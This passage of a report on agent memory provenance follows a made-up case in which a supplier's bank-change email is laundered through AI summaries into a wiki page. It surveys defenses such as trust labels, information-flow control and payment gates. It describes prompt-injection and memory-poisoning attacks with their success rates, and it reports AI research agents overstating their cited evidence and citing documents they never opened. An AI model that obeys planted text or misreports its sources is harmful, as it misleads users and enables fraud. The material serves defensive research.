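activity(copy, 2026-11-16T10:00:00, 2026-11-16T10:00:02)
used(copy, crmNote)
wasGeneratedBy(wikiLine, copy)
wasAssociatedWith(copy, wikiAgent, wikiPrompt)
wasDerivedFrom(wikiLine, crmNote, [ prov:type='prov:Quotation' ])
```

A payment agent that followed the derivations backward would get from the wiki line to the CRM note, then to the email and its author, who works for Alder. Only the wiki line's derivation from the CRM note is marked as a quotation, PROV's type for copied text, so anyone looking for the step that changed the wording can go straight to the mail agent's summary of the email.

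PROV has no built-in relation for checking a claim, so the "checkedBy" entry is a custom addition, which the standard allows. Without it, a reader couldn't tell whether nobody had checked the claim or nobody had recorded the check. An actual check should be recorded as its own activity, with finance's approval log as an input and a named employee responsible. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) uses PROV this way so that an auditor can see which evidence supports a claim, which model version drafted it and who approved it.

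A derivation shows only that a source influenced a claim, so Wang and colleagues add separate relations for support and invalidation. If content passed from a source into a claim but nobody has recorded that the source supports the claim, they list the link only as a candidate. Both links in Alder's record would be candidates.

The record of a claim's source can itself be wrong, since a mail agent that drops "Alder says" from a note could also enter "finance" as the speaker. It is safer for ordinary software to fill in whatever it can, such as the sender's address. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extended PROV for AI agents and built software that automatically saves each prompt and response, along with the model's name and settings. They demonstrated it on a planned system for metal 3D printing, in which an agent's decision about one layer affects its decision about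 the next. A user could trace a bad decision back to its inputs, but the demonstration didn't measure how often this would reveal the cause.

### Labels on pages and labels on claims

Alder's wiki page probably has other lines besides the one about bank details. Suppose it has five, each from a different source:

| Line on Alder's page | Source | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| The contract ends in June 2027 | The signed contract | A company lawyer |
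| We paid the last invoice on November 2 | The company's payment system | An accountant |
| The new film is recyclable | Alder's sales team | Nobody |
| Delivery takes ten days | A driver's guess | Nobody |
| Finance approved new bank details | An email from Alder's clerk | Nobody |

A page like Alder's needs a label on each claim. A label on the whole page could list all five sources, but it wouldn't show which line came from which source, so someone with a question about the bank details might have to open every one. A single trust rating for the page would be worse, because a high rating would make the driver's guess look reliable and a low one would cast doubt on the contract. Page labels take less work and work well for a page with one source, such as a scanned contract.

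*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes several ways to measure such labels. The first is coverage:

coverage = claims with a complete path to their sources ÷ all claims

If the driver's guess had no recorded origin, the page's coverage would be 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Another measure, soundness, is a score from 0 to 1 for whether a source implies the claim that cites it. The bank-details line has a complete path, so it counts toward coverage, but its soundness score should be low because the email shows only that Alder claims to have approval. The paper also measures how many minutes an expert needs to verify a claim using the record.

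*NumTrace* (2026) labels each number in a financial report with its exact position in the source, what it is supposed to measure (including the company, period and unit), and what the number at that position actually measures. If the agent calculated the number, the label also includes the formula. These labels would expose a sales figure copied from the wrong year, even if the citation led to the right page.

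Splitting a page into claims takes extra work and can introduce errors. If the wiki agent writes "Alder's recyclable film arrives in ten days", that sentence has two sources, and a label naming only one would be misleading.

### Memories that separate evidence from claims

Jin and colleagues built MEMIR, a memory system that stores different types of entry to keep agents from confusing their sources. A span is an exact passage from a past conversation. A cue is a search aid, such as a name, date or topic. A claim is a factual statement that a model writes from the spans, and only claims may serve as facts in an answer.

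Let S be the set of all spans, and sup(x) the spans that support an item x. Every cue and claim must satisfy

∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S

which means that it has at least one supporting span. A search can match any of the three types, but the system replaces each match with the claims linked to it and discards matches that have none. The answering model receives each claim with its spans and dates, plus an instruction to say when the evidence is insufficient.

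Jin and colleagues tested MEMIR on LoCoMo, which has 1,540 questions about 10 long conversations, and on BEAM-100K, which has 400 questions about 20 longer ones. Every system used GPT-4.1-mini as its model. The table gives scores out of 100 from an AI judge.

| Test | Type of question | MEMIR | Best competing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | One fact | 89.5 | 87.4 |
| LoCoMo | Several facts combined | 70.2 | 74.8 |
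| LoCoMo | Time | 84.6 | 80.7 |
| LoCoMo | Open-domain | 61.9 | 60.4 |
| BEAM-100K | Resolving contradictions | 32.3 | 20.6 |
| BEAM-100K | Declining to answer when it should | 37.5 | 25.0 |
| BEAM-100K | Average of all ten types | 48.3 | 40.7 |

Keeping the types apart helped most on BEAM-100K, although the system still handled most contradictions badly. It did worse than some competitors at combining facts, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the answering model. Writing the extra entries also takes more computation.

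Alder's note could satisfy MEMIR's rule by linking the claim "Finance approved new bank details" to the clerk's sentence as its span. The rule requires a link, but it doesn't test whether the span justifies the claim. A reader could at least compare the two.

Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, also restrict what an answer may cite. Their system stores a record with each item x:

π(x) = ⟨o(x), t(x), ev(x)⟩

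Each item records its type of origin (such as a document, a conversation or an inference), the time the system created it, and a pointer to the evidence. Under a rule called the "citation lock", the model can cite only items it opened while answering the question, and every claim in the answer must have support from at least one cited item. Otherwise the system must decline to answer. One part of the system, called documentary memory, holds lasting facts such as a user's preferences. A fixed procedure builds it from notes the user has curated, so a model cannot reword them.

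Software can enforce the first requirement by preventing the model from citing an item it hasn't opened. The second requires a judgment about what the item supports. A model can still misreport a document it has opened, so Zhu and Wu's claim that this software restriction structurally excludes fabrication is too strong.

Agent Zero Memory scored 95.6% on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about past conversations, and 93.6% on LoCoMo. These scores were 0.7 and 1.1 points above the best published results, but those results came from different test set-ups. Zhu and Wu didn't test the system without the lock or without documentary memory, so the scores don't show how much either contributed.

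*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes a system that marks a fact's old value as superseded when a new one arrives, but keeps the old value and its source. On questions about facts that had changed, removing superseded passages from the search results cut outdated answers from 19.4% to 10.9%. However, a later value normally supersedes an earlier one, so Alder's email would probably displace the old account number.

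All these tests measure recall of what people said, including which statement came last, but not resistance to outsiders who plant false statements. A system that remembered the clerk's claim and cited the email would do well on them even if finance had approved nothing. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalog that evaluates the complete chain of provenance.

### How often citations support their sentences

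Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports and then fetched the pages they cited. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of the links worked and over 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the facts attributed to them. The true support rates may be somewhat higher, because the test applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and the model may not have meant the citation to cover all of them.

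More searching made the citations less accurate. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of facts supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who only glanced at them wouldn't notice the decline.

Other tests have given higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests differ in their questions and scoring, so no single rate describes AI citations in general.

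Models also leave out sources they used. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee et al., 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran controlled tests on the same companies' models. Invented links were rare, at 1–2%, but the citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30–46% of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14–53% of claims rested on search results the answer never cited. If a company's agent did the same, an answer based on Alder's email might cite only the contract.

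A claim can also overstate a source that partly supports it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the main conclusions of AI-written reports with the evidence for and against them in the cited documents. One report stated that a training method "fundamentally resolves" a problem that, according to its sources, the method only reduces. Depending on the set of questions, GPT-5.6 Sol materially overstated the evidence in 25–27% of its conclusions, Claude Opus 5.5 in 45–54%, and Gemini Deep Research in 85–93%. The exact rates are uncertain because an AI judge made the ratings, and a human reviewer agreed with 62% of the overstatements it flagged in a sample.

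Agents may overstate conclusions partly because they cite documents they haven't read. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, so they relied largely on search results. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone helped much less.

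### What a signature proves

A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a source. The signer's software computes a code from the text and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly that text. The signed text can still be false, because Alder's clerk could have signed the email and been wrong about finance. If Alder's mail server signs outgoing messages automatically, a criminal who takes over the mailbox will also get a valid signature.

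The clerk's signature also wouldn't cover the CRM note, because the note has different words. The mail agent could sign the note, but that would prove only that the mail agent wrote it. *ProvenAI* (2026) points out that even if every document in a RAG system is authentic and every citation refers to a passage the system retrieved, uncited passages may have shaped the answer.

Signatures may be more useful for protecting the origin record itself. If someone changed the speaker in a signed record from Alder's clerk to finance, the signature would no longer match. Wang and colleagues found few reports of this kind of protection among the agent systems they surveyed.

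### Private sources and lost records

An origin record can expose more than the claim does. All staff may be able to read Alder's wiki page, but the email behind it could include the clerk's mobile number or a confidential price. Software that saves every prompt, as Souza and colleagues' does, could also save a copy of the whole email. In an example from W3C, the provenance record refers to restricted documents only by their identifiers. If a company did the same, all staff could see that the bank details came from an outside email, but only authorized staff could open the email, and the rest would have to trust the label.

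Copying text between products can remove the record of its origin. If an employee pastes the sentence from the wiki into a spreadsheet, usually only the words are copied. PROV gives different systems a common format for exchanging origin records, but both products have to support it. The link can disappear even within one company's software, as apparently happens when an employee saves one of Microsoft's email summaries to a CRM.

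### Whether anyone uses the record

A complete and accurate record lets a reader check a claim, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will. The payment agent could receive Alder's full PROV record and pay the invoice without following any of its links.

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested how AI auditors use the material they receive. Six agents each handled one step of a simulated supply chain and filed a report, which could name the step where the agent suspected a fault. Arslan planted a fault at one step and asked an auditor to find it. In 95% of cases, an auditor that read the reports named a step that some agent had already suspected.

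In one set of runs, when no agent had suspected the right step, the auditor found it only 4.1% of the time from the agents' reports, compared with 60.3% from the raw documents. Deleting the suspected step from the reports, while keeping the agents' observations, raised the rate to 45.2%. But when an agent had suspected the right step, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. The main auditor was a fairly small model, but the deletion also helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 when the agents were wrong, by 8.5 to 39 percentage points.

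An earlier conclusion is therefore worth showing to a checker only if it is usually right. A company checking a payment to Alder could give an agent the clerk's email and finance's approval log, but not the mail agent's unsupported note.

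## Carrying trust labels through summaries

A trust label can work even if nobody reads it. Software attaches the label to each item on arrival, copies it to anything an agent makes from that item, and checks it before the agent acts. If the software labels Alder's email as coming from an outsider, the CRM note and wiki page made from it get the same label, and the payment agent can't use them to justify a payment.

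### Information-flow control

Computer scientists call this approach information-flow control, and its basic ideas date from the 1970s. In 1976, Dorothy Denning described security labels as a lattice, an ordered set in which every combination of labels has one correct result. When the labels stand for trust and run in a single order, the result is the lowest one. If an agent makes a text y from sources x₁ to xₙ, then

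label(y) = min(label(x₁), …, label(xₙ))

A summary of a finance memo and an outsider's email is therefore only as trusted as the email.

In 1977, Kenneth Biba set out rules for protecting trusted data from corruption. The strictest version forbids a program to read material less trusted than itself or write to records more trusted than itself. A mail agent trusted to update the CRM could therefore never read a supplier's email. Designs for AI agents use a looser version, in which the agent may read anything, but once it reads less trusted material, whatever it writes takes that material's lower label. Only an endorsement, a recorded decision by someone authorized to make it, can raise the label again.

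### Why the text alone isn't enough

Software can track untrusted data through an ordinary program by following exact values from one place in memory to another. This fails when a language model paraphrases. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) gives the example of a web page with hidden instructions for a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo, paraphrased in an analyst's language. The memo reveals the patient's cancer treatment, but a search for the note's original wording finds nothing.

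In the Alder case, exact matching would link the account number on the wiki page to the email, because the agents copied the digits. But it would probably miss the reworded approval that releases the payment.

Reading the text more cleverly can't fully solve this either. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, proved a limit for any software that decides from text alone whether to allow an action, such as a payment to an account named in a document. If p(honest) is the probability that it allows the payment when a legitimate sender wrote the document, and p(forged) the probability when an attacker did, then

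p(honest) − p(forged) ≤ TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the attacker's documents differ from honest ones, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (never alike). Software that relies only on text must treat identical texts the same way, so if TV is 0.1 and the software accepts 95% of honest documents, it must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. A criminal can bring TV close to 0 by copying the form of a real change-of-bank notice.

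A label kept outside the text doesn't have this limit because it adds information that the text lacks. It can distinguish Alder's emails from finance's records, but it can't show whether Alder's clerk or a criminal using the clerk's mailbox sent an email.

### FIDES, CaMeL and the end of a session

Two designs from 2025 apply information-flow control to agents. CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, divides the work between two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program. The second reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address, but can't use tools. While the program runs, CaMeL records where each value came from and checks that origin against a policy before a tool call. An email can therefore supply a value but can't add a step to the program. FIDES, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, labels what the agent reads for trust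 and secrecy, and blocks sensitive tool calls that would break its policy on those labels.

Either design could stop a payment if the agent read Alder's email and paid the invoice in one session. But the Alder chain runs through several sessions and two databases, and the labels last only as long as the session that made them. Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *Memlineage* that FIDES doesn't carry its labels across a memory write. In an example from Cai and colleagues, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast in one session and puts it in a report days later. The second session starts with an ordinary look-up in the agent's own memory, and FIDES has no record of where the forecast came from.

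Compaction also weakened CaMeL a little. When Fei and colleagues ran it on 36 banking tasks after compaction, the attacker's action succeeded in 3. It succeeded in none when they removed the planted text from the summary.

### Reconstructing influence afterwards

NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues released in April 2026, tries to recover the lost connections from an agent's logs. It builds a graph of what the agent read, stored, retrieved and did, and saves the graph between sessions. For each sensitive action, it first searches the action's details for outside material. It checks for exact markers, then shared strings, then passages with similar meanings, comparing long documents piece by piece.

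An outside text can also change what an agent does without any of its words appearing in the action. If NeuroTaint finds no matching content, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action if the outside text had been neutral. For Alder, the payment agent clearly would not have paid the new account if the clerk's email had contained no news, so NeuroTaint would report that the email influenced the payment.

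Cai and colleagues tested it on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, outside material really did influence a sensitive action.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Influences found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, which prevents actions rather than explaining them afterwards. Cai and colleagues also wrote the scenarios around the kinds of influence NeuroTaint is designed to detect. On two older public tests of unsafe actions, the two systems scored almost the same. Most of NeuroTaint's misses came after repeated paraphrasing, and most of its false alarms came from actions that were only on the same topic as the outside text.

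NeuroTaint's main drawback is that it checks the logs after the agent has acted, so it could help the company trace a bad payment but wouldn't stop it.

### Attaching labels to memory entries

MemLineage, from May 2026, gives each of an agent's memory entries a signature, a trust label and links to the earlier entries that influenced it, all recorded as the agent works. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1, and an untrusted label passes along every link whose weight is above a threshold. The software refuses sensitive actions that rely on an entry with an untrusted ancestor.

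Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage with signatures alone in three scripted attacks. Signatures stopped the attack in which the attacker wrote to the memory without a valid key, but not the two in which the agent itself signed the harmful entry. MemLineage stopped all three. In a smaller test with live models, an agent summarized an outside document and used the summary in a later session. GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defense and in none of 20 with MemLineage.

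The weights are a weak point. The simplest setting gives every retrieved entry a weight of 1, which keeps the label but marks entries the source barely affected. A model can judge the weights instead, but its estimates may fall as summaries pile up. In one of Ouyang and Hou's examples, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one is 30% weaker:

w(K) = 0.9 × 0.7^(K − 1)

With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label disappears at the fifth link, where the weight is about 0.22, and MemLineage treats the entry as trusted. It also treats an entry as trusted if nobody recorded a link. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on entries without recorded parents, but it also blocked a legitimate request that the user had saved directly.

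### Xu and colleagues' memory firewall

Xu and colleagues, whose July 2026 paper supplied the earlier example of the monitor-setup workflow, propose a more complete design. It stores each memory as a record with six fields:

m = (c, s, τ, h, r, e)

| Field | Meaning | Entry for Alder's CRM note |
|---|---|---|
| c | Content | "Finance approved new bank details" |
| s | Source | An email from Alder's clerk |
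| τ | Trust level | External |
| h | History of changes | Summarized by the mail agent |
| r | Risk labels | Payment |
| e | Whether it derives from outside material | Yes |

The model writes only the note's content. The platform uses its own logs to fill in the fields that determine the note's authority, so writing "user-confirmed" in the content does not increase that authority.

There are six trust levels, and the gate, the software that checks proposed actions, requires a minimum level for each type of action.

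| Trust level, lowest first | Actions it can support |
|---|---|
| Unknown | None |
| External | Searching and reading |
| Trusted tool | Searching and reading |
| User history | Also opening saved pages and workflows |
| User confirmed | Also payments, messages, deletions and password changes |
| System | All of these |

The central rule limits each claim in a memory rather than the memory as a whole. If q is a claim that matters to an action, and supp(q) is the set of observations that support it, then

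auth(q) ≤ min{auth(o) : o ∈ supp(q)}

A claim can have no more authority than its least trusted supporting source, unless a recorded approval matches the user, the target of the action, the type of risk and the scope. The scope can include an expiry date or a maximum amount.

The gate must also identify which memories support an action. It uses explicit references when the agent supplies them. Otherwise, it compares details such as account numbers and web addresses with those in the memory records. If several memories match, it uses the lowest trust level among them. If the match is unclear, it considers everything the agent retrieved. Reading outside data through a trusted tool doesn't raise that data's trust level.

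#### What the tests found

Xu and colleagues first measured how often a planted instruction led to an unauthorized action in a later task with no defense in place. With Qwen2.5-14B writing the memories, the attack succeeded in 28 of 30 synthetic cases. They also used cases based on AgentDojo, a public test in which agents read planted instructions while doing banking, travel and office tasks. The laundering rate is the share of attacks in which the memory presented outside material as the user's own history, workflow or confirmation.

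| Model that wrote the memories | Synthetic cases: attack success | AgentDojo cases: laundering | AgentDojo cases: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.267 | 0.958 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.867 | 0.990 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.567 | 1.000 | 0.104 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.490 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.125 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.800 | 0.969 | 0.052 |

Counting successful attacks isn't enough. In the AgentDojo test, most of these memories didn't lead to a harmful action, but nearly all had gained authority they shouldn't have, and a different task might have triggered them.

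When the labels were correct and the risk policies were fixed, the gate blocked every unauthorized high-risk action and allowed every action a user had confirmed. Xu and colleagues obtained the same result on 3,680 web pages from another public test, where text filters let through more than 60% of the attacks.

The perfect score is not very surprising, because the attacks relied on outside material to authorize an action, and the gate blocks exactly that. The tests show that the software applies this rule correctly and doesn't block confirmed actions, but the score depends mostly on the assumption that the labels are correct.

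The design needs both the labels and the gate. In synthetic cases with Qwen2.5-3B, attacks still succeeded 96.7% of the time when the source was written into the memory's text but there was no gate. A gate without reliable labels stopped every attack but also blocked every action that the user had confirmed. When a model was asked to infer the source from the text, a strict version blocked all legitimate actions, and a lenient one let through 98% of attacks.

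#### Alder's payment under the rule

Suppose the payment agent proposes to pay the next invoice to Alder's new account. The gate searches for records that contain that account number and finds the wiki page. The page came from the CRM note, which came from the clerk's email, so the page's trust level is "external". A payment requires the level "user confirmed", so the gate blocks the payment or requests confirmation. An earlier confirmation of Alder's old account wouldn't count, because it applies to a different number.

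The gate would do the same even if finance really had approved the account that morning, because it checks only whether the note's source can authorize a payment, not whether the note is true. Once an authorized person confirms the new account, the payment can go ahead.

A company would need to adjust the trust order somewhat. If the agent looked up finance's approval log through a trusted tool, the result would rank below "user history" and couldn't authorize the payment either. The company would probably want an entry in that log to count as a recorded approval.

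### Requiring two independent sources

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* describes a design that ties an item's authority to the channel through which it arrived. Nothing an agent later does to the text can raise that authority. An action based on an outsider's statement can still go ahead if two independent trusted sources support the same value, or if the user authorizes that exact action. For Alder, the two sources might be the company's supplier registry and a confirmation from the bank. Ten copies of the clerk's email would not qualify as independent trusted sources, so the rule also deals with circular reporting.

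The paper tested three ways of laundering a claim: having the agent summarize it, having a trusted tool repeat it, and planting several copies that seem to agree. Across eight models from six companies, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, these methods succeeded 68% of the time without a defense, 47% of the time against a system modeled on MemLineage, and never against the origin-bound design. That design still allowed all legitimate actions that had enough support. The MemLineage imitation did badly because the test assumed that summarizing destroys the recorded link, whereas MemLineage's own tests mostly kept it.

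The labels were in a separate log, so they also survived rewriting by Mem0, a memory product that uses a model to extract facts before saving them. The attack rate fell from 50% to zero.

A second source adds protection only to the extent that it is independent of the first. The attack failed when the attacker controlled one trusted source, but succeeded 67% of the time when the attacker controlled two independent ones. Two services that rely on the same upstream data should count as one source, so the company has to know what each service relies on.

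### Authorization across compaction

Some security systems use the user's request to determine what an agent may do. Progent, for example, turns the request into a list of permitted tools and values and blocks everything else. Fei and colleagues found that long sessions need a new list for each request, which Progent can make. When the list was fixed at the start, the agent completed the second of two tasks in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent made a new list.

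Compaction undermines this when the agent program puts the summary back into the conversation as a user message, as happened in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in Claude Code and Codex. Progent then treats the whole summary as the user's request, including anything it repeats from documents. This doesn't require a forged speaker label, unlike the attack that Dabirsiaghi's code check was designed for.

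One test closely resembles the Alder case. The user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, which states a different number as fact. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. When Progent's new list was based on the summary, it allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%) with GPT-4o writing the list, and in 59% with GPT-5.5. When the list was based on the user's own messages, it never allowed that payment. The agent paid the attacker in 33 of 80 trials using the list based on the summary.

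When the attacker planted commands, the models that wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, marked the attacker's details as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept them. They rarely marked an account number that the attacker had presented as ordinary data, as we would expect from the limit on text-only decisions.

With Fei and colleagues' repair, the agent still reads the summary, but the security system, Progent, receives only the user's original messages, word for word. Each message has a code that shows it is genuine, and another code covers the complete list in order, so an attacker can't insert, repeat or remove a message. In 40 attacked tasks, 7 harmful actions went through without the repair. None went through with it while the agent worked from the summary.

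OpenAI made a similar change to Codex's action reviewer on October 15, 2026, so that it no longer attributes summaries to the user. When Fei and colleagues added a false payment request to a saved summary, the older version approved 5 of 33 attempted actions and the new one approved none. Their own version of this simpler filter accepted replayed messages and messages spliced into the record if the agent could edit the file that stored the messages.

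The repair protects only what the user states. If a user tells the payment agent to "pay Alder's invoice", the agent has to get the account number from the company's records, so those records still need their own trust labels.

### Wrong and missing labels

All these designs depend on correct labels. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when some are wrong. Forging 10% of user confirmations let through 9% of attacks, and marking 10% of risky actions as harmless let through 11%. Missing labels were safer, because the gate treats an unlabeled source as unknown. With 20% of source labels missing, no attack succeeded, but the gate blocked 19% of legitimate actions.

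A company could easily get the labels wrong by treating its own wiki as a trusted tool. If the connection between the CRM and the wiki doesn't carry the labels across, every page counts as internal material, and the gate will approve content it should have blocked. Employees can cause the same problem by pasting text. Fei and colleagues count anything a user pastes into a message as the user's own words, so pasting in Alder's email removes the outsider's label.

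### When everything becomes untrusted

Since combining sources can only lower a label, a store may gradually fill with untrusted records. Suppose each source has a 10% chance of being an outsider's. If a page draws on n independent sources, the chance that it ends up untrusted is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

That is 41% for five sources and 88% for twenty. A gate that blocks all of these pages would stop much of the company's work, and one that requires confirmation each time would get employees into the habit of clicking "yes".

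Labeling each value separately helps. Ouyang and Hou scripted 13 actions in which trusted and untrusted material appeared together. Under a rule that distrusted the whole context, none of the actions could be completed. Checking each value blocked all the attacker's values and still allowed 9 of the 13 to be completed, sometimes by replacing an untrusted value with a trusted one. For Alder, such a replacement could mean paying the old account finance already has on file, which would be right if a criminal had sent the email but a nuisance if Alder had closed the account.

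Trust labels are harder to carry through a summary that mixes sources. In "Pay Alder's $4,000 invoice to the new account", the amount might come from a contract and the account from an email. Software can separate them if the agent passes each value in its own field. This is much harder if the agent builds a single value from several passages, and *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* lists that as an unsolved problem.

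### Old models and single agents

The models in Xu and colleagues' main table date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters, so the attack rates are weak evidence about current agents. Newer models resist many attacks. In live Claude Code sessions, Fei and colleagues found that summaries kept a planted instruction's account number in 19 of 20 cases. But the summaries also recorded that the agent had declined the instruction, and Progent left the number off its list. When a notice simply gave the attacker's number under "Rent account", Progent's list allowed the payment in 4 of 5 sessions. Ordinary code makes the gate's own decisions, so they don't depend on how capable the model is.

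A bigger gap is that neither Xu and colleagues nor *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* tested several agents sharing records. The Alder chain has three agents, a CRM and a wiki, and any connection between them could drop the label.

### A blocked payment and a believed page

Even a perfect gate leaves the false sentence on Alder's wiki page. Xu and colleagues' rules let agents read and repeat outside material, because an assistant that couldn't would be useless. If a manager asks whether finance has approved Alder's new account, an agent may find the page and answer yes. The gate doesn't check that answer, because answering a question isn't a risky action. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* reports that planted memories kept biasing answers at a high rate under every defense it tested, including its own.

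The gate therefore limits a claim's authority but doesn't correct a reader's mistaken belief about how well supported the claim is. The planner who reads that Alder is closing a warehouse would still be misled.

The false belief can also affect the payment through the confirmation step. When the gate stops the payment, it might require a supervisor to confirm the new account. The supervisor reads on Alder's wiki page that finance has approved the details, and confirms. The gate then has a genuine confirmation from an authorized person for the matching account number, so it releases the money. Xu and colleagues exclude cases in which an attacker tricks someone into a real confirmation, but here the company's own page misleads the supervisor, so nobody has to trick them.

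## Approving, correcting and withdrawing records

A supervisor who confirms Alder's new account after reading the company's own wiki adds authority to the claim but no evidence. A better approval process would have the supervisor check another source.

### What an approval should record

An endorsement is the legitimate exception to the rule that a summary can't be more trusted than its sources. Suppose that finance phones Alder on the number in the signed contract, learns that the change of bank is real, and approves the new account. A useful endorsement would have five parts:

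| Part | Entry for Alder | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Alder's new account number, in full | The approval could seem to cover everything else on the page |
| Approver | The finance director | Someone without the power to approve bank changes could approve this one |
| Evidence seen | A call to the number in the contract | Nobody could tell a real check from a second reading of the clerk's email |
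| Permitted use | Paying Alder's invoices up to $10,000 | An agent could use the approval for a large advance payment |
| Expiry | June 2027, when the contract ends | The approval could outlast the facts, as the TableWorks permission did |

A general "reviewed" tick on the wiki page shows later readers that somebody clicked it, but not whether that person checked the account number or only corrected the spelling. If the wiki agent adds a line the next day, the tick may seem to cover that line too. Software can prevent this by attaching each endorsement to the exact words it covers and canceling it when those words change.

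If agents write 200 notes a day and each check takes five minutes, endorsing every note would take almost 17 hours of staff time a day. If only ten of those notes concern payments or permissions, checking just those ten would take 50 minutes. The other 190 can stay in the store without an endorsement. Staff can still read them, but agents can't use them to justify a payment.

### How often reviewers miss errors

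Reviewers who read a draft still miss mistakes. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some with errors planted by the researchers. The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The error may also have remained in some of the drafts they edited.

Such an approval is weak evidence that a note is correct. Suppose a reviewer approves every correct note and 40% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that a note is correct by 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. If there was a 10% chance that finance had approved Alder's account, the reviewer's approval of the note raises that chance to only 22%.

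Alder's note could be harder to judge than a medical reply. A doctor may know enough to recognize bad advice, but nothing in "Finance approved new bank details" looks wrong. The reviewer would have to check finance's log, so the approval form should ask what they found there. The form should also show the clerk's own words beside the note, so the reviewer can easily see that the note leaves out "Alder says".

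### Rechecking an early decision

Agents often make a decision once and reuse it for the rest of a task. In *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) studied what happens when that decision is wrong. In one of their examples, a user asks for the Northwind Global account, then tells the agent to add a note to it, change its renewal date and email its owner. An agent that picks Northwind Labs by mistake will alter the wrong record twice and email the wrong person.

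They built 200 tasks of this kind around calendars, CRM records, documents and tickets. In 160 of them, they planted a wrong identification in the agent's history, then counted the wrong actions that followed across eight models.

| Defense | Wrong actions | Needless questions to the user | Tasks completed without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29% |
| Agent must keep the first identification | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0% |
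| Same model checks again | 261 | 2,044 | 27% |
| Small separate model checks again | 189 | 2,056 | 25% |

When researchers fixed an agent's first identification to the wrong record, making the agent keep it tripled wrong actions overall and multiplied them by 8.5 for Claude Opus 4.5. An increase was expected because the rule held the agent to the error, and the researchers call the effect partly mechanical. When the researchers planted no error, the rule kept agents from switching to a wrong record partway through a task, which they otherwise did in 18% of the tasks they had begun correctly.

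The separate model cut wrong actions by 79%. It received only the user's original request and a list of possible records, so the planted history couldn't influence it. Each check took about 0.3 seconds. The larger drawback was that agents asked the user far more questions, although some of those may have been sensible when the history and the request disagreed. Agents also finished slightly fewer tasks without error than they did with no defense.

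Alder's wiki page resembles the fixed identification because every agent that reads the page adopts its conclusion. But the 79% figure doesn't apply to written records. In the experiment, the user's request was correct, so returning to it gave the right answer, whereas the clerk's email was wrong. Picking a record from a short list is also easier than judging whether a sentence is true. The experiment's tasks had at most eight steps and used invented data.

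### Withdrawing the claim about Alder

Now suppose that finance never approved the account and discovers the mistake after the company has paid one invoice. Deleting the wiki page would leave the CRM note and other copies in place, and would destroy evidence of what the payment agent read. A fuller withdrawal has five steps:

1. Quarantine the claim. Staff stop agents from retrieving the page and the note, and hold any pending payments to the new account. They keep the text for investigators and update the search index, because a search system may go on using a deleted file for a while, as Copilot did.
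2. Find every record derived from the claim, by following the derivation links forward from the clerk's email.
3. Recheck the records that also have other support.
4. Correct the records that have none.
5. Review the actions that people and agents have already taken.

If all the earlier examples had happened at this one company, the work would look like this:

| Record | What it relies on | What the company should do |
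|---|---|---|
| CRM note | The clerk's email | Correct it to say what Alder claimed and that finance had not approved |
| Bank details on Alder's wiki page | The CRM note | Correct them in the same way |
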